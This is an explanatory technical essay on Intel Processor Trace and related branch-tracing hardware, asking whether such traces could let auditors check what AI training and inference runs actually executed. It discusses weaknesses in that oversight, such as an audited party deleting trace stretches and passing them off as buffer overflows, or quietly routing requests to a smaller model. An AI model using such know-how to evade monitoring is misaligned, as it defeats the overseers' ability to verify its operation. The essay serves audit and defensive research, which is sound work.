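# Hardware branch tracing as evidence for auditing AI training and deployment

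## Branches, traces and the question an auditor asks

Hardware branch tracing is a feature of some processors that records the path a program takes through its instructions as it runs. Programmers use these records to find bugs and slow code, and security researchers use them to detect when an intruder has taken over a program. The best-known version is Intel Processor Trace (Intel PT), which Intel offers on successive generations of its Xeon server processors and describes as mainly a debugging and profiling tool. Intel PT produces packets of trace data, which a software decoder uses to rebuild the program's path.

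A less familiar use of such a record is to give it to an outside auditor. Companies that train or run large AI models make claims about what their machines did, for instance that a particular, tested version of a model answered the public's requests. An auditor needs evidence from the machines to check such a claim, and a branch record provides some. Its usefulness depends on what the branches of an AI run can reveal and on who controls the machine that records them.

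### Branches and the map of a program

A processor executes instructions in the order in which they lie in memory until it reaches one that can send it elsewhere. That instruction is a branch, and the order of execution that results from all the branches is the program's control flow. A direct branch jumps to an address fixed in the code. An indirect branch jumps to an address that the program works out while it runs. Take a short program that handles refunds:

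```
1   read amount
2   if amount > 100
3       action = refer
4   else
5       action = pay
6   call action(amount)
7   write "finished"
```

`refer` and `pay` are functions defined elsewhere in the program. In machine code, line 2 becomes a conditional direct branch. The processor either continues to line 3 or jumps to line 5, and the code contains both addresses. After line 3, another direct branch skips over line 5. Line 6 is an indirect call, because the processor goes to whatever address the variable `action` holds at that moment. Whichever function runs, it ends with a return, which sends the processor back to the address that the call saved, here the address of line 7. Burow, Carr and colleagues (2016) point out in *Control-Flow Integrity* that a return is in effect an indirect jump too, since its destination depends on where the call came from.

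A control-flow graph maps these possibilities. Its nodes are basic blocks, stretches of code that the processor always enters at the top and leaves at the bottom, and its edges are the permitted jumps between them. The refund program has seven blocks: lines 1 and 2 together, line 3, line 5, line 6, the body of `refer`, the body of `pay`, and line 7. The first block has edges to line 3 and line 5, which both lead to line 6. Line 6 has edges to `refer` and `pay`, which both lead to line 7. A refund of 250 goes through line 3 and `refer`, while a refund of 20 goes through line 5 and `pay`.

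Anyone who has the code can reconstruct either route from one bit for the choice at line 2 and the addresses reached by the call at line 6 and by the return. The record does not include the refund amount, so a reader can tell that it exceeded 100 but not whether it was 250 or 2,500.

The map also allows paths that no correct run takes. When each edge is checked separately, it permits a run that passes through line 3 and then enters `pay`. Burow and colleagues give a 17-line example of the same problem and add that every known method of deriving the graph from the code alone includes some superfluous edges.

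### Why intruders go after returns and indirect jumps

C and C++ programs often contain errors that let an attacker overwrite the program's data. Such an attacker can do little with direct branches, because their destinations are part of the code, which modern systems protect against writing. But the destinations of indirect calls and returns are commonly stored in data memory. An attacker who can overwrite `action` just before line 6, or a saved return address before the function returns, can choose where the processor goes next.

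de Clercq and Verbauwhede (2017), in *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)*, describe what followed as an arms race. Intruders at first brought their own code with them. When processors began refusing to execute anything in data memory, intruders turned to the code already present, and learned to string together fragments of the victim program, each ending in a return, into a computation that its programmers never wrote. Every instruction in such an attack is a genuine instruction of the program. An inspection of the files on disk, or of the code in memory, finds nothing wrong, because only the order of execution has changed.

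Branches are of interest because most attacks, however they begin, eventually produce a jump that the program would not normally make. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) turned this observation into a policy that execution must follow a path in a graph fixed ahead of time, and many later defences build on it. They acknowledged that an attack which stays within the graph gets through. For example, if an intruder changes `amount` from 250 to 20 before line 2, the program follows a path that the graph allows but makes a wrong payment. If the intruder instead swaps `refer` for `pay` in `action`, each edge is still legal, and only someone who reads the whole path can see the mismatch.

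Another reason researchers wanted the processor itself to do the monitoring was that a software monitor often keeps its working data in memory that an attacker may be able to reach, whereas a chip's circuitry does not change when a program goes wrong. De Clercq and Verbauwhede therefore recommend doing as much of the security-critical work as possible in hardware.

### How an AI run divides between processors

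A present-day AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that combines them with an input to compute an output. Training sets the weights. A program runs the model on data, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference uses the weights to answer a request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from extra computation during inference. An auditor who looked only at the initial training run would therefore miss much of what produces these gains.

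Both kinds of work use two kinds of processor. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* calls the central processor (CPU) and its memory the host, and the graphics processor (GPU) and its memory the device. GPUs are the most familiar accelerators, which are chips that do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. A program that runs on a GPU is called a GPU kernel, which is different from the kernel of an operating system. According to NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++*, a GPU kernel usually starts on a command from the CPU.

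When a language model serves the public, the host CPU splits incoming text into tokens, schedules the requests and launches the GPU kernels (*Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, 2026). In mainstream systems, the host also takes part in every step of generation. *Blink* (2026) describes how control returns to the host after each step to update the batch of requests and dispatch the next piece of work. This arrangement may not last, since *Blink* proposes a design that takes the host CPU out of the loop. Most of the arithmetic on the weights, however, happens on the accelerator, while Intel PT records branches on the host. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) notes that checks on CPU control flow alone cannot show what code the GPU loaded or how that code ran, and that GPUs have no publicly available counterpart to Intel PT.

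### What the auditor asks, and of whom

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that, whatever form rules on AI take, much of the work of checking them is identifying which models, data and code somebody used. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a narrower case, in which an auditor or client has sent a request to a named model and wants to know whether that model produced the answer or the provider quietly passed the request to a smaller, less capable one.

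Auditors currently answer such questions largely by asking the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, which they consider the best that current audits achieve, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At the next level, auditors gather direct evidence over months but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

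In computer security, the prover is the party whose machine is under examination, and the verifier is the party that checks the evidence. The verifier cannot rely on the prover's own logs if the prover can edit them. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls such logs self-certifying, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes the problem as "the witness is also the suspect". Signing the logs does not solve this problem, because a signature proves only that the holder of a key produced the record, not what software held the key.

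Remote attestation is the standard response. Typically, the prover's machine computes a digest, or short fingerprint, of each piece of software it loads while starting up. The verifier sends a fresh random number. A protected component of the prover's machine signs the digests together with that number, using a secret key that the rest of the machine cannot read. The verifier then checks the signature, compares the digests with those it expected, and uses the random number to check that the answer isn't a replay of an old one.

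This only works if there is a base component that deserves to be trusted without further proof. That component is the root of trust. One definition in *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, calls it "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". *RFC 9334*, the internet engineers' reference description of attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, explains that in practice the verifier trusts this component because its manufacturer vouches for it.

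Attestation is often used with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE by its assurance that unauthorised parties cannot read or alter the data in use there, or alter the code. Those parties may include the operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the hardware. The owner's inclusion matters most for an audit, because the owner may be the party under suspicion.

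Attestation shows only what software the machine loaded. Chantasantitam and colleagues call this a static snapshot and note that somebody could later replace the weights, divert the execution path, or tamper with the routing that picks a model for each request. The main reason to consider a branch trace as audit evidence is that it covers the period after the snapshot.

### The argument in five premises

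The case for using it runs by analogy. A branch record can show the owner of a machine that an intruder has diverted a program. A comparable record might then show an auditor that the owner ran something other than what the owner declared. Five premises have to hold before the auditor can lean on it:

1. Recording is cheap enough to leave on.
2. The record is complete.
3. The audited party cannot suppress or alter it.
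4. The record bears on what the auditor wants to know.
5. The outsider can trust the chip that made it.

The sources disagree about the overhead of tracing. Intel describes the performance impact as minimal, and Lindenmeier and colleagues say much the same of hardware tracing in general. *NeuroScalar* (2025), which needs traces to predict processor performance, says that existing methods, including Intel PT, typically have too much overhead to run unobtrusively on machines in the field. Both claims may be biased, since *NeuroScalar* proposes a competing trace collector and Intel is a vendor that gives no figure for "minimal". The overhead probably depends on the program being traced and will have to be measured.

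Gaps in a trace make tampering harder to detect. If a trace sometimes loses data for innocent reasons, a prover can delete a stretch it wants to hide and blame the ordinary losses. An auditor could accept a trace that is tamper-evident (nobody can alter it without leaving a sign) rather than tamper-resistant (hard to alter in the first place), but only if honest gaps do not produce the same sign as tampering.

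The analogy with intrusion detection is weakest on who controls the record. In intrusion detection, the machine's owner installs the monitor, keeps the trace and wants it to be accurate. Research in that field can therefore trust the operating system, and some of it does so explicitly. Lindenmeier and colleagues, for example, trust the operating system, the GPU drivers and the measuring software itself. In an audit, the owner runs all of these and may want to mislead the auditor. Success against intruders therefore does not show that a monitor would work in an audit.

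A branch trace may also lack the information an auditor needs. The refund program's trace left out the amount because it was data, and a model's weights are data too. Two versions of a model that share the same code could therefore leave very similar branches on the host, even if they behave very differently. The auditor might then be unable to tell which model ran, even from a complete and authentic trace recorded with little overhead.

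Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer rather than removing the need for it. The audited firm, or a data centre it pays, also holds the device, and Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible. The Confidential Computing Consortium places the more sophisticated physical attacks outside what TEEs are meant to resist. An untrustworthy chip would also damage an audit more than high recording costs would. If continuous recording is too expensive, an auditor may still learn something from samples, but a trace from a chip that nobody can vouch for is worth no more than the company's own log.

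The whole argument borrows from security practice, and nobody has established it as an audit method. No published system appears to audit a data-centre AI deployment with Intel PT. The two closest works, both from the second half of 2026, monitor execution with added software and don't use the processor's trace. *WarpGuard*, by Lindenmeier and colleagues, follows CPU and GPU execution together on a small embedded board of the kind used in robots. EVOLVE, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, is designed for server processors and runs inside a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE that encloses an entire virtual machine. EVOLVE checks a model's memory writes and indirect calls as they happen, and gives the verifier a signed report of whether the requested operation ran without interference.

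## How Intel Processor Trace records a program's path

The overhead of tracing and the completeness of its record both depend on what the processor writes. Intel (2022) sets out the format in its *Software Developer's Manual*. Intel PT almost always leaves out anything that a reader can work out from the program's code. This keeps the record small enough to make while the program runs, but reading it requires the code and takes far more work than making it.

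### From a branch to a packet

Intel PT produces a packet only where the code alone does not determine which instruction runs next. It therefore records nothing within a basic block or for an unconditional direct jump or call.

At each conditional branch, Intel PT records one bit, which is 1 if the processor jumped ("taken") and 0 if it carried on to the next instruction ("not taken"). It collects these bits into taken/not-taken (TNT) packets. A short TNT packet holds up to six of these bits in one byte, and a long one holds up to 47 in eight bytes, so a full packet of either size uses less than 1.4 bits per branch.

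An indirect jump or call could go anywhere, so one bit is not enough to record its destination. Intel PT instead writes a target IP (TIP) packet, which contains the destination address ("IP" stands for instruction pointer, the address of an instruction). Successive destinations often lie close together, so the processor can shorten the full eight-byte address to as few as two bytes by dropping the upper bytes that match the last address it wrote.

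Returns are indirect branches too, but most of them go back to the instruction after the matching call. For these, the processor can write a single "taken" bit instead of an address, and the decoder gets the destination from its own list of the 64 most recent calls that have not yet returned. If a return goes anywhere else, for example because an attacker has redirected it, the processor writes a TIP packet with the actual destination address.

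Interrupts and errors can stop a program at any instruction, not just at branches. The code doesn't show where this happened, so Intel PT writes a flow-update packet (FUP) with the address where the program stopped, and then a TIP packet with the address of the code that handles the event.

### The refund program as bytes

In this example, the refund program has already read the amount, and a compiler has laid out the rest as follows. The addresses are invented, and `refer` and `pay` contain no branches except their final returns.

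```
401000   compare amount with 100
401003   if not greater, jump to 40100e
401005   action = refer
40100c   jump to 401015
40100e   action = pay
401015   call action
401017   write "finished"
```

401200   refer: ...  return
401300   pay:   ...  return
```

Tracing begins at address 401000, which the processor records. After that, Intel's packet definitions give these bytes, in hexadecimal:

| Branch | Refund of 250 | Bytes | Refund of 20 | Bytes |
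|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional jump at 401003 | not taken | `04` | taken | `06` |
| Direct jump at 40100c | no packet | – | not reached | – |
| Indirect call at 401015 | TIP, 401200 | `2d 00 12` | TIP, 401300 | `2d 00 13` |
| Return | as expected | `06` | as expected | `06` |

The whole path of a 250 refund takes five bytes, `04 2d 00 12 06`. In the TIP packet, `2d` marks the packet type and shows that two address bytes follow. They are the lower half of 401200, low byte first. The processor omits the upper part because it matches the starting address. In practice, the processor would usually hold the final bit until other bits joined it or another packet forced it out.

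To reconstruct the path, a decoder starts at 401000 and walks through the machine code. At 401003 it needs a bit, so it takes the 0 from the first byte and continues to 401005. It follows the jump at 40100c without using the trace. At 401015 it needs an address, so it reads the TIP packet and restores the missing upper bytes. It then adds 401017 to its list of pending returns and moves to 401200. At the end of `refer`, it reads the "taken" bit and returns to 401017.

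The two attacks on this program described earlier leave different traces. Replacing `refer` with `pay` during a refund of 250 gives `04 2d 00 13 06`, a combination that no correct run produces. Lowering the amount to 20 before the comparison gives the same bytes as a legitimate refund of 20.

Some processors also delay TIP packets until a TNT packet fills or something else forces the processor to output both. The trace of the 250 refund could then be `0a 2d 00 12`, with both bits in one byte before the address. The decoder can still recover the path because the code determines whether the next branch needs a bit or an address.

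*PTrix* (2019), which describes a tool that uses Intel PT to look for bugs, works through a similar example with a real program. It sets the packets beside the disassembled code and concludes that an analyst can reconstruct the instruction trace "fully and perfectly". That is right for a short program when the trace is intact and the analyst has the exact code. With long traces from busy machines, part of the trace or the exact code is often missing.

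### Starting points, clocks and processes

A decoder that starts in the middle of a trace cannot identify where one packet ends and the next begins. To solve this, the processor regularly inserts a packet stream boundary (PSB), a 16-byte pattern that no other sequence of packets can produce. Software can set the interval between PSBs to between 2 kilobytes and 64 megabytes of trace, depending on the processor. After each PSB, the processor writes packets that restate its current state, including its position in the code, and restarts compression. A decoder can therefore start at any PSB without reading the earlier trace, and several decoders can work on different parts of the trace at once.

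Several kinds of timing packet help a reader work out when events happened. A TSC packet contains the processor's time-stamp counter, an MTC packet marks a regular tick, and a CYC packet counts processor cycles since the previous CYC packet. *HardRace* (2024), a tool for finding errors in programs that run several threads (strands of execution) at once, dates each packet by adding cycle counts to the last time stamp. It then compares these dates with the operating system's log of thread switches to work out which thread produced each packet.

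Addresses alone do not identify a program, because two programs can use the same addresses for different code. When tracing includes the operating system, Intel PT also records changes to CR3, a register that points to the memory map of the running process. Anyone reading the trace still needs the operating system's record of which process used which CR3 value and which files it had loaded. Matching a path to named software therefore requires both the trace from the processor's circuitry and a record from ordinary software on the machine under examination.

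### Filters and the way to memory

Intel PT has filters that limit what it records, because tracing everything is rarely practical. Software can restrict tracing to user programs or the operating system, to a single CR3 value, or to up to four ranges of code addresses. The processor writes a packet to mark the start of tracing when execution enters a selected range, and another to mark the end when execution jumps out. A reader can see that the program left the range but not what it did outside. Software can also set a range that ends the trace when execution jumps into it.

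Petlan's *perf*, a proposed change to Red Hat's version of Linux, adds support for another way to record less, which Intel requested: starting a trace when a chosen event occurs, such as the program reaching a particular function, instead of recording the entire run.

The packets pass through a small buffer inside the processor and then go to physical memory. They bypass the hardware that translates addresses and the caches, where the processor keeps the data it uses most. As *HardTaint* (2024) notes, this limits the effect on the traced program, because the trace doesn't compete with the program's data for cache space. Software picks the destination, which can be one block of memory or a chain of separate blocks. Some platforms can instead send the trace to a dedicated debugging port.

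When a block fills up, the processor can be configured to move on to the next block, return to the beginning and overwrite the oldest packets, or stop tracing. It can also interrupt the operating system so it can save the data. No packet type includes a signature, so the trace format doesn't protect the data from alteration once it is in memory.

### Slowing the program, storing the trace, decoding it

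Intel's claim of a minimal performance impact concerns only the slowdown of the traced program. Even so, writing the trace uses memory bandwidth, and a program that branches often produces a larger trace. According to Intel's manual, switching off TNT packets typically shrinks a trace by 40 to 75 per cent, with a corresponding drop in overhead, but the decoder can then no longer follow conditional branches. That may be acceptable for a use that needs only indirect calls, but the trace would no longer show the refund program's decision at line 2.

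But the *perf-intel-pt* page of the perf Manual, the documentation for Linux's standard performance tool, lists the performance impact among Intel PT's limitations and says it varies with the use and the processor. *Full-speed Fuzzing* (2018) uses earlier papers to project an overhead of 19 to 35 per cent for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs. Neither that projection nor Intel's "minimal" is a measurement on a server that feeds GPUs.

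Storage is a much larger problem. The perf Manual puts the output at hundreds of megabytes per second per core. Its own example of a small sorting program is gentler, with 3.9 megabytes from a run of 58 milliseconds, or about 68 megabytes per second. An illustrative sum shows what such rates would mean for continuous tracing:

- At 200 megabytes per second, 64 cores produce 12.8 gigabytes per second, or about 1.1 petabytes a day.
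- At the sorting program's rate, the same 64 cores produce about 376 terabytes a day.

These figures assume that every core is busy all day and the trace is unfiltered. A real host would probably produce less, but even a tenth of the higher figure is 110 terabytes a day per machine, and a large training run uses thousands of machines.

Collecting a trace takes as long as the program runs, but decoding it can take 100 to 1,000 times longer, according to an example in the perf Manual. At that rate, an hour of trace from one core would need 100 to 1,000 hours of processing. If the work divides evenly, keeping up with 64 busy cores would occupy between 6,400 and 64,000 others. *HardTaint* speeds up decoding by tracing selectively and decoding in parallel, but parallel decoding doesn't reduce the total amount of computation.

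A faster option in the perf tool ignores the TNT packets and doesn't walk through the code. It recovers indirect branches, interrupts, and the places where tracing started and stopped, but misses conditional branches and direct calls. The manual suggests using it to find interesting periods to examine with the full decoder.

Linux offers two ways to avoid storing the trace continuously. In snapshot mode, it writes the trace to a circular buffer and saves the latest part when triggered. In sampling mode, it attaches a short piece of trace, 4 kilobytes by default, to another event that the processor is counting. Both modes suit programmers looking for the cause of a crash or a slow function, but they give an auditor evidence only about the periods saved. A sample can show that the declared program ran at the moments sampled, but not what ran in between, and its value depends on the audited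 party being unable to predict those moments.

So at best, only the recording itself has low enough overhead to leave on. Keeping every packet from a busy host takes a lot of storage, and decoding every packet isn't feasible with the tools that the perf Manual describes. An auditor could store more of the trace than anyone decodes and then examine selected stretches, since decoding can start at any PSB.

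### Where the record is incomplete

Sometimes the processor produces packets faster than it can send them to memory. When its internal buffer fills, it drops packets until there is room. It then writes an overflow packet, followed by the address at which tracing resumes. The decoder can continue from there, but the path taken during the gap is lost. If cycle counting is on, the trace may show how long the gap lasted, although a long gap can make the counter wrap around and give a misleading figure. Intel describes these overflows as rare but gives no rate.

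Memory buffers can fill up too. *Inspector* (2016), a system that records how data passes between the threads of a program, reported gaps whenever the perf tool could not keep up with the processor. The current perf manual describes the same problem. Linux must copy the trace out of the buffer before the processor can reuse the space, and tracing stops for a while if the copying falls behind. The driver, the part of the operating system that runs the tracing hardware, then marks the record as truncated. A late interrupt can cause a similar loss.

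The processor writes the overflow packet, but the driver writes the truncation mark, and the audited party runs the driver. The audited party could therefore delete part of the trace and make the gap look like data lost to a full buffer.

Even a complete trace can be unreadable, because the decoder needs the exact machine code that ran, and some programs generate new code while running. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler, for example, translates a program into machine code just before running it, and that code may never be saved to a file. The Linux kernel also modifies parts of its own code. For kernel tracing, the perf tool can copy the kernel's code from the running machine, and the manual recommends making this copy under the same conditions as the trace.

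The perf tool stores an identifier for each executable file it encounters, but the decoder needs the file itself. It also needs the operating system's log of which files were in memory, where, and when. If a file is missing or the log doesn't match, the decoder reports an error and loses track of the program's path. An auditor could therefore interpret the packets only if the audited company handed over its host software or let somebody decode the trace on its premises.

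Intel PT also leaves some code out by design. It produces no branch packets inside a production enclave of Intel SGX, a kind of TEE that protects part of a program, though timing packets may continue. The software that manages virtual machines can suppress packets that a decoder needs.

Packets reach memory after a delay, and Intel guarantees no maximum for it. A monitor that reads the trace during a run is therefore always behind the program, and it can be sure of having every packet only after software has switched tracing off and flushed the buffer.

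### Branches without data

Even a complete trace omits the program's data, such as the refund amount. *Implementation of Live Reverse Debugging in LLDB* (2021), a study of debuggers that can step backwards through a run, rejects Intel PT as a full solution because it does not record changes to registers and memory.

Software can use the PTWRITE instruction to copy a chosen number into the trace. Intel introduced it after the first generations of Intel PT, and it works only where the programmer or a tool has inserted it into the code. *HardTaint* uses it to follow data from an untrusted source through a program. *HardRace* uses it to record memory reads and writes so that it can identify threads that interfere with each other.

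PTWRITE handles four or eight bytes at a time. An eight-byte value takes a ten-byte packet, so logging data this way takes at least a quarter more space than the data itself. This is reasonable for a few identifiers or memory addresses, but impractical for all the weights of a large model. PTWRITE packets are also less trustworthy than branch packets, which record what the processor observed, because a dishonest program can supply a false value for the processor to record.

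Some Intel processors can also record samples of their registers in the trace, including those used for vector arithmetic. These samples do not require an instruction in the program, but software has to request them, and each is an isolated snapshot. Neither addition makes Intel PT a general record of computation.

### What other processors offer

Intel had two ways of recording branches before Intel PT. The traditional one, according to *Inspector*, is Branch Trace Store, which writes the full source and destination address of every branch to memory. This takes at least 16 bytes per branch, where Intel PT often needs one bit. The other, Last Branch Record, uses a small set of registers to hold only the most recent branches, up to 32 on the processors that Intel's manual covers. Each new branch displaces the oldest, so maintaining the list adds little overhead. This short history is enough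 for some purposes. For example, according to the perf Manual, Intel PT currently has no advantage over Last Branch Record for helping a compiler to optimise frequently used code.

Arm's tracing system is called CoreSight. *A novel lightweight hardware-assisted static instrumentation approach for ARM SoC* (2018) uses its program-flow trace, which has 11 packet types, and decodes the packets as they arrive with programmable circuitry next to the processor. This avoids the wait for a software packet decoder but requires extra hardware. According to *μAFL* (2022), which presents a tool for testing microcontroller software, Arm's trace packets record whether a conditional branch jumped, where an indirect branch went and when an exception occurred, and a decoder matches them with the disassembled code, as on Intel's chips.

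RISC-V, an openly licensed processor design, has a specification called Efficient Trace that likewise reports only what a reader cannot infer from the program. Chip designers can choose whether to include it, so a given RISC-V processor may not support tracing.

The host processors in AI servers come from several of these families. NVIDIA's DGX H100 and DGX B200 servers use Intel Xeon processors, a line that supports Intel PT. Its GB200 systems use Grace, a processor with Arm cores whose design includes a trace unit. Other GPU servers use AMD's EPYC processors. AMD's public documentation describes short lists of recent branches, comparable to Last Branch Record, but no full branch trace like Intel's.

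Even on a processor that has Intel PT, an auditor can use it only if the firmware, the operating system and, in a rented virtual machine, the cloud provider's software all make it available. The earliest processors with Intel PT could not trace at all while running virtual machines. An audit method that relied on Intel PT would have no equivalent on an EPYC host and would need a different decoder for Grace.

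## Detecting intrusions from branch traces

Security researchers have been building intrusion detectors on processor branch records for well over a decade. Nearly all of these detectors compare the recorded jumps with a description of the jumps the program may make. A stricter description lets the detector catch more attacks but takes more work to check, and much of the research is about making stricter checks practical.

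### Which jumps a policy permits

Control-flow integrity (CFI) is a policy that a program may take only permitted jumps. A checker on the same machine tests or enforces it as the program runs. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues, 2026) defines the simplest form of CFI formally. If a run passes through the blocks v₀, …, vₙ, then every consecutive pair (vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) must be an edge in the control-flow graph.

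Most checkers examine only indirect branches, the ones that an intruder can redirect. Researchers divide these into forward edges (calls and jumps) and backward edges (returns). Returns are easier to check because the matching call nearly always determines where each one should go. The permitted destinations of a forward edge have to come from an analysis of the program, which is often imprecise.

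De Clercq and Verbauwhede call a policy fine-grained if it permits only the edges of the graph. A coarse policy replaces the graph with simpler rules, such as requiring an indirect call to land at the start of some function. A policy can also be stateful, meaning that the permitted destinations depend on what the program has done so far. The usual example is a shadow stack, a separate list of pending return addresses that the checker compares with each return.

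Suppose that the refund program belongs to a larger one, which also contains a function `close_account` and a complaints routine that calls `refer`. The policies then differ as follows:

| Policy | Where the call at line 6 may go | Where `refer` may return to |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | The start of any function, including `close_account` | The instruction after any call in the program |
| Fine | `refer` or `pay` | Line 7, or the instruction after the call in the complaints routine |
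| Stateful | Only `refer` if the run went through line 3 | Only the instruction after the call that the program actually made |

Of the three rules, only the stateful one would catch the intruder who swaps `refer` for `pay` during a refund of 250. Working systems come close to this ideal for returns but not for forward jumps.

*GRIFFIN* (Ge, Cui and Jaeger, 2017) describes a checker of the same name and shows that the policy it enforces determines how much of an Intel PT trace it has to decode. A coarse policy needs only the destination of each jump, which the packets contain. The checker can skip returns that the processor has compressed to a single bit, because the processor has already matched them with their calls. A fine policy also needs the origin of each jump, which Intel PT leaves out, so the checker has to walk through the machine code to recover it. A shadow stack needs every call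 and return in order, including direct calls, which produce no packets.

### From the branch to the verdict

GRIFFIN runs inside the Linux kernel. Because the trace lags behind the program, GRIFFIN delays the program's requests to the operating system.

When the monitored program jumps, the processor writes a packet to a 64-kilobyte buffer. Whenever a buffer fills up, GRIFFIN checks its contents on other processor cores while the program keeps running. It also checks when the program makes one of ten sensitive system calls (requests to the kernel), which include starting another program, changing which memory is executable, and sending data over a network. GRIFFIN pauses the program at these calls and passes the request to the kernel only after checking every outstanding jump.

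During a check, several worker threads decode different buffers at the same time. For a fine policy, they look up each source-destination pair in a large bit table, where 1 means permitted. Shadow stack checks are harder to split among workers, because a return in one buffer may belong to a call in another. Each worker therefore only lists the calls and returns it finds, and a final stage goes through the lists in order. It adds the return address to the shadow stack at each call and compares the top of the stack with the actual destination at each return.

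*Bratter*, which proposes new checking instructions for RISC-V processors, objects that checkers of this kind cannot prevent an attack because they detect it only after analysing the trace. The objection holds for the jump itself. In *PT-CFI*, another 2017 paper, Gu, Zhao and colleagues accept that an intruder may run several code fragments before the checker notices, but they argue that the intruder needs system calls to do any harm, and their checker holds those back too. This argument is reasonable for harm outside the program, such as sending out stolen files, if the list of sensitive calls is complete. It does not cover damage to the program's own data in memory, which needs no system call.

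The delay between an attack and its detection can be considerable. PT-CFI took 0.03 seconds to report an attack on a small test program and 0.05 seconds for one on Nginx, a widely used web server. GRIFFIN sometimes fell far behind the program it was checking. Under its strictest policy, the unread trace of a program that plays the board game Go reached 445 megabytes.

### Checkers that follow rules

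*CFIMon* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2012), the forerunner of these systems, predates Intel PT and uses Intel's older and bulkier Branch Trace Store. It first scans the program's code and lists the start of every function and every instruction that follows a call. An indirect call must go to an address on the first list and a return to an address on the second. Both rules are coarse because they accept any address on the relevant list. A scan cannot list the destinations of indirect jumps, so CFIMon learns them from training runs of the program.

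CFIMon classes a jump that was absent from its training data as suspicious rather than illegal, since training may have missed a rare but legitimate path. In the published tests, it raised an alarm when more than three of the last 20 branches were suspicious. Training worked partly because jumps in a real program vary little in their destinations. In the web server Apache, 94.7 per cent of the indirect branches that ran had a single destination, and only 9 out of 7,736 branches had more than ten.

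Xia and colleagues tested CFIMon by attacking five versions of real server programs and two small programs written for the purpose. They used injected code, calls diverted to library functions, and, for the four programs where it was possible, chains of code fragments ending in returns. CFIMon detected every attack and raised no false alarms during several days of ordinary use on servers. They did not test attacks built from indirect jumps instead of returns, but argue that CFIMon would catch them. They concede that an intruder who knows about CFIMon could try to exploit its delay or its tolerance for suspicious branches, though they think such an attack would be hard to construct.

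Three groups independently published CFI checkers based on Intel PT in 2017. Full decoding is slow, and each group solved this problem differently.

PT-CFI enforces a policy only for returns. During training, it builds a graph of which recorded destinations follow which, without decoding the code. In normal use, it lets a program continue as long as each step matches this graph. When a step is not in the graph, PT-CFI decodes the trace and rebuilds the shadow stack. If the step is a return that does not match the stack, PT-CFI stops the program at the next sensitive system call. If the step is a forward jump, it adds the step to the graph and lets the program continue.

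Gu and colleagues describe this as a perfect policy for returns. That is true of the shadow stack, but PT-CFI consults the shadow stack only for steps it has not seen before. Their security test consisted of the two attacks mentioned above. PT-CFI caught both and raised no false alarms.

FlowGuard, by Liu and colleagues, also trains on common paths and decodes only the less common ones. It covers forward jumps as well as returns, but according to Ge and colleagues, neither FlowGuard nor PT-CFI can enforce a fine-grained policy on forward jumps, because their fast paths never recover where a jump came from.

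GRIFFIN can decode everything it traces because it stores information about each block of code the first time the block runs, and programs run the same blocks repeatedly. The perf Manual's warning about slow decoding therefore applies to a particular tool, not to all decoders. GRIFFIN's strictest standard policy combines a fine-grained rule for forward jumps with a shadow stack. GRIFFIN also supports a stateful rule for forward jumps, but it applies only where a caller passes on a fixed function, and few calls qualify.

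Programs that generate code as they run were difficult to check. Ge and colleagues had to modify the Firefox browser's compiler for web scripts so that it never changed existing code in place, because otherwise the checker would have compared old traces with new code. Even then, they set no real policy for forward jumps within the generated code and only measured the overhead that checking them would add.

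Ge and colleagues tested GRIFFIN's security with RIPE, a deliberately vulnerable program with 850 exploits. Only 82 of the exploits still worked on a current system, even after the researchers switched off some standard protections, and GRIFFIN caught them all. They call this a sanity check, which seems right. The coarse policy also caught all 82, so the test cannot show whether the stricter policy is worth its overhead.

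None of these tests included an intruder who studies the checker and adapts to it. The results establish that a branch trace very reliably exposes ordinary diversions of control flow, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would expose a determined opponent. Coarse rules have fared badly against such opponents, and de Clercq and Verbauwhede cite attacks that defeated them.

### Detectors that learn from examples

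Other researchers have replaced explicit rules with neural networks trained on traces. *HeNet* (Chen, Sultana and Sahita, 2018) converts the contents of the TNT and TIP packets into numbers from 0 to 255, treats each number as the brightness of a pixel, and divides the result into images of 224 by 224 pixels. It then uses a network first trained to classify photographs, and retrained on these images, to label each image as benign or malicious. HeNet averages the images' scores over the whole trace and reports an attack if the average exceeds 0.5.

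Chen and colleagues recorded Adobe Reader 9.3, an old PDF viewer, opening 348 benign files and 299 malicious ones on 32-bit Windows 7. HeNet correctly classified all 53 of the traces they set aside. It also classified 98.1 per cent of single images correctly, and wrongly flagged 0.73 per cent of the benign ones.

The gap between those results comes from the averaging. The published counts imply that a benign trace had roughly 1,500 images, so around 11 of them would have set off false alarms if each image had been judged separately. Averaging removes such errors, but it could also hide an attack that occupies only a small part of a long run. One malicious trace scored only 0.62 because the attack spent much of its time in a very common text-comparison function.

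The test was also small, with only 31 benign traces out of 53. A detector that wrongly flagged 9 per cent of harmless files would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 31. A 9 per cent false alarm rate would be far too high for a program that people use all day.

*DeepCheck* (Zhang, Chen and Niu, 2019) trains a separate network for each program on much shorter pieces of control flow. It builds a control-flow graph from the program's code, adds paths seen in Intel PT traces, and cuts the graph into chains of two or three blocks, which serve as benign examples. For malicious examples, it randomly joins blocks that have no connection in the graph. This produced between about 150,000 and 407,000 chains per program for Adobe Flash Player, Nginx, the file server ProFTPD and Firefox.

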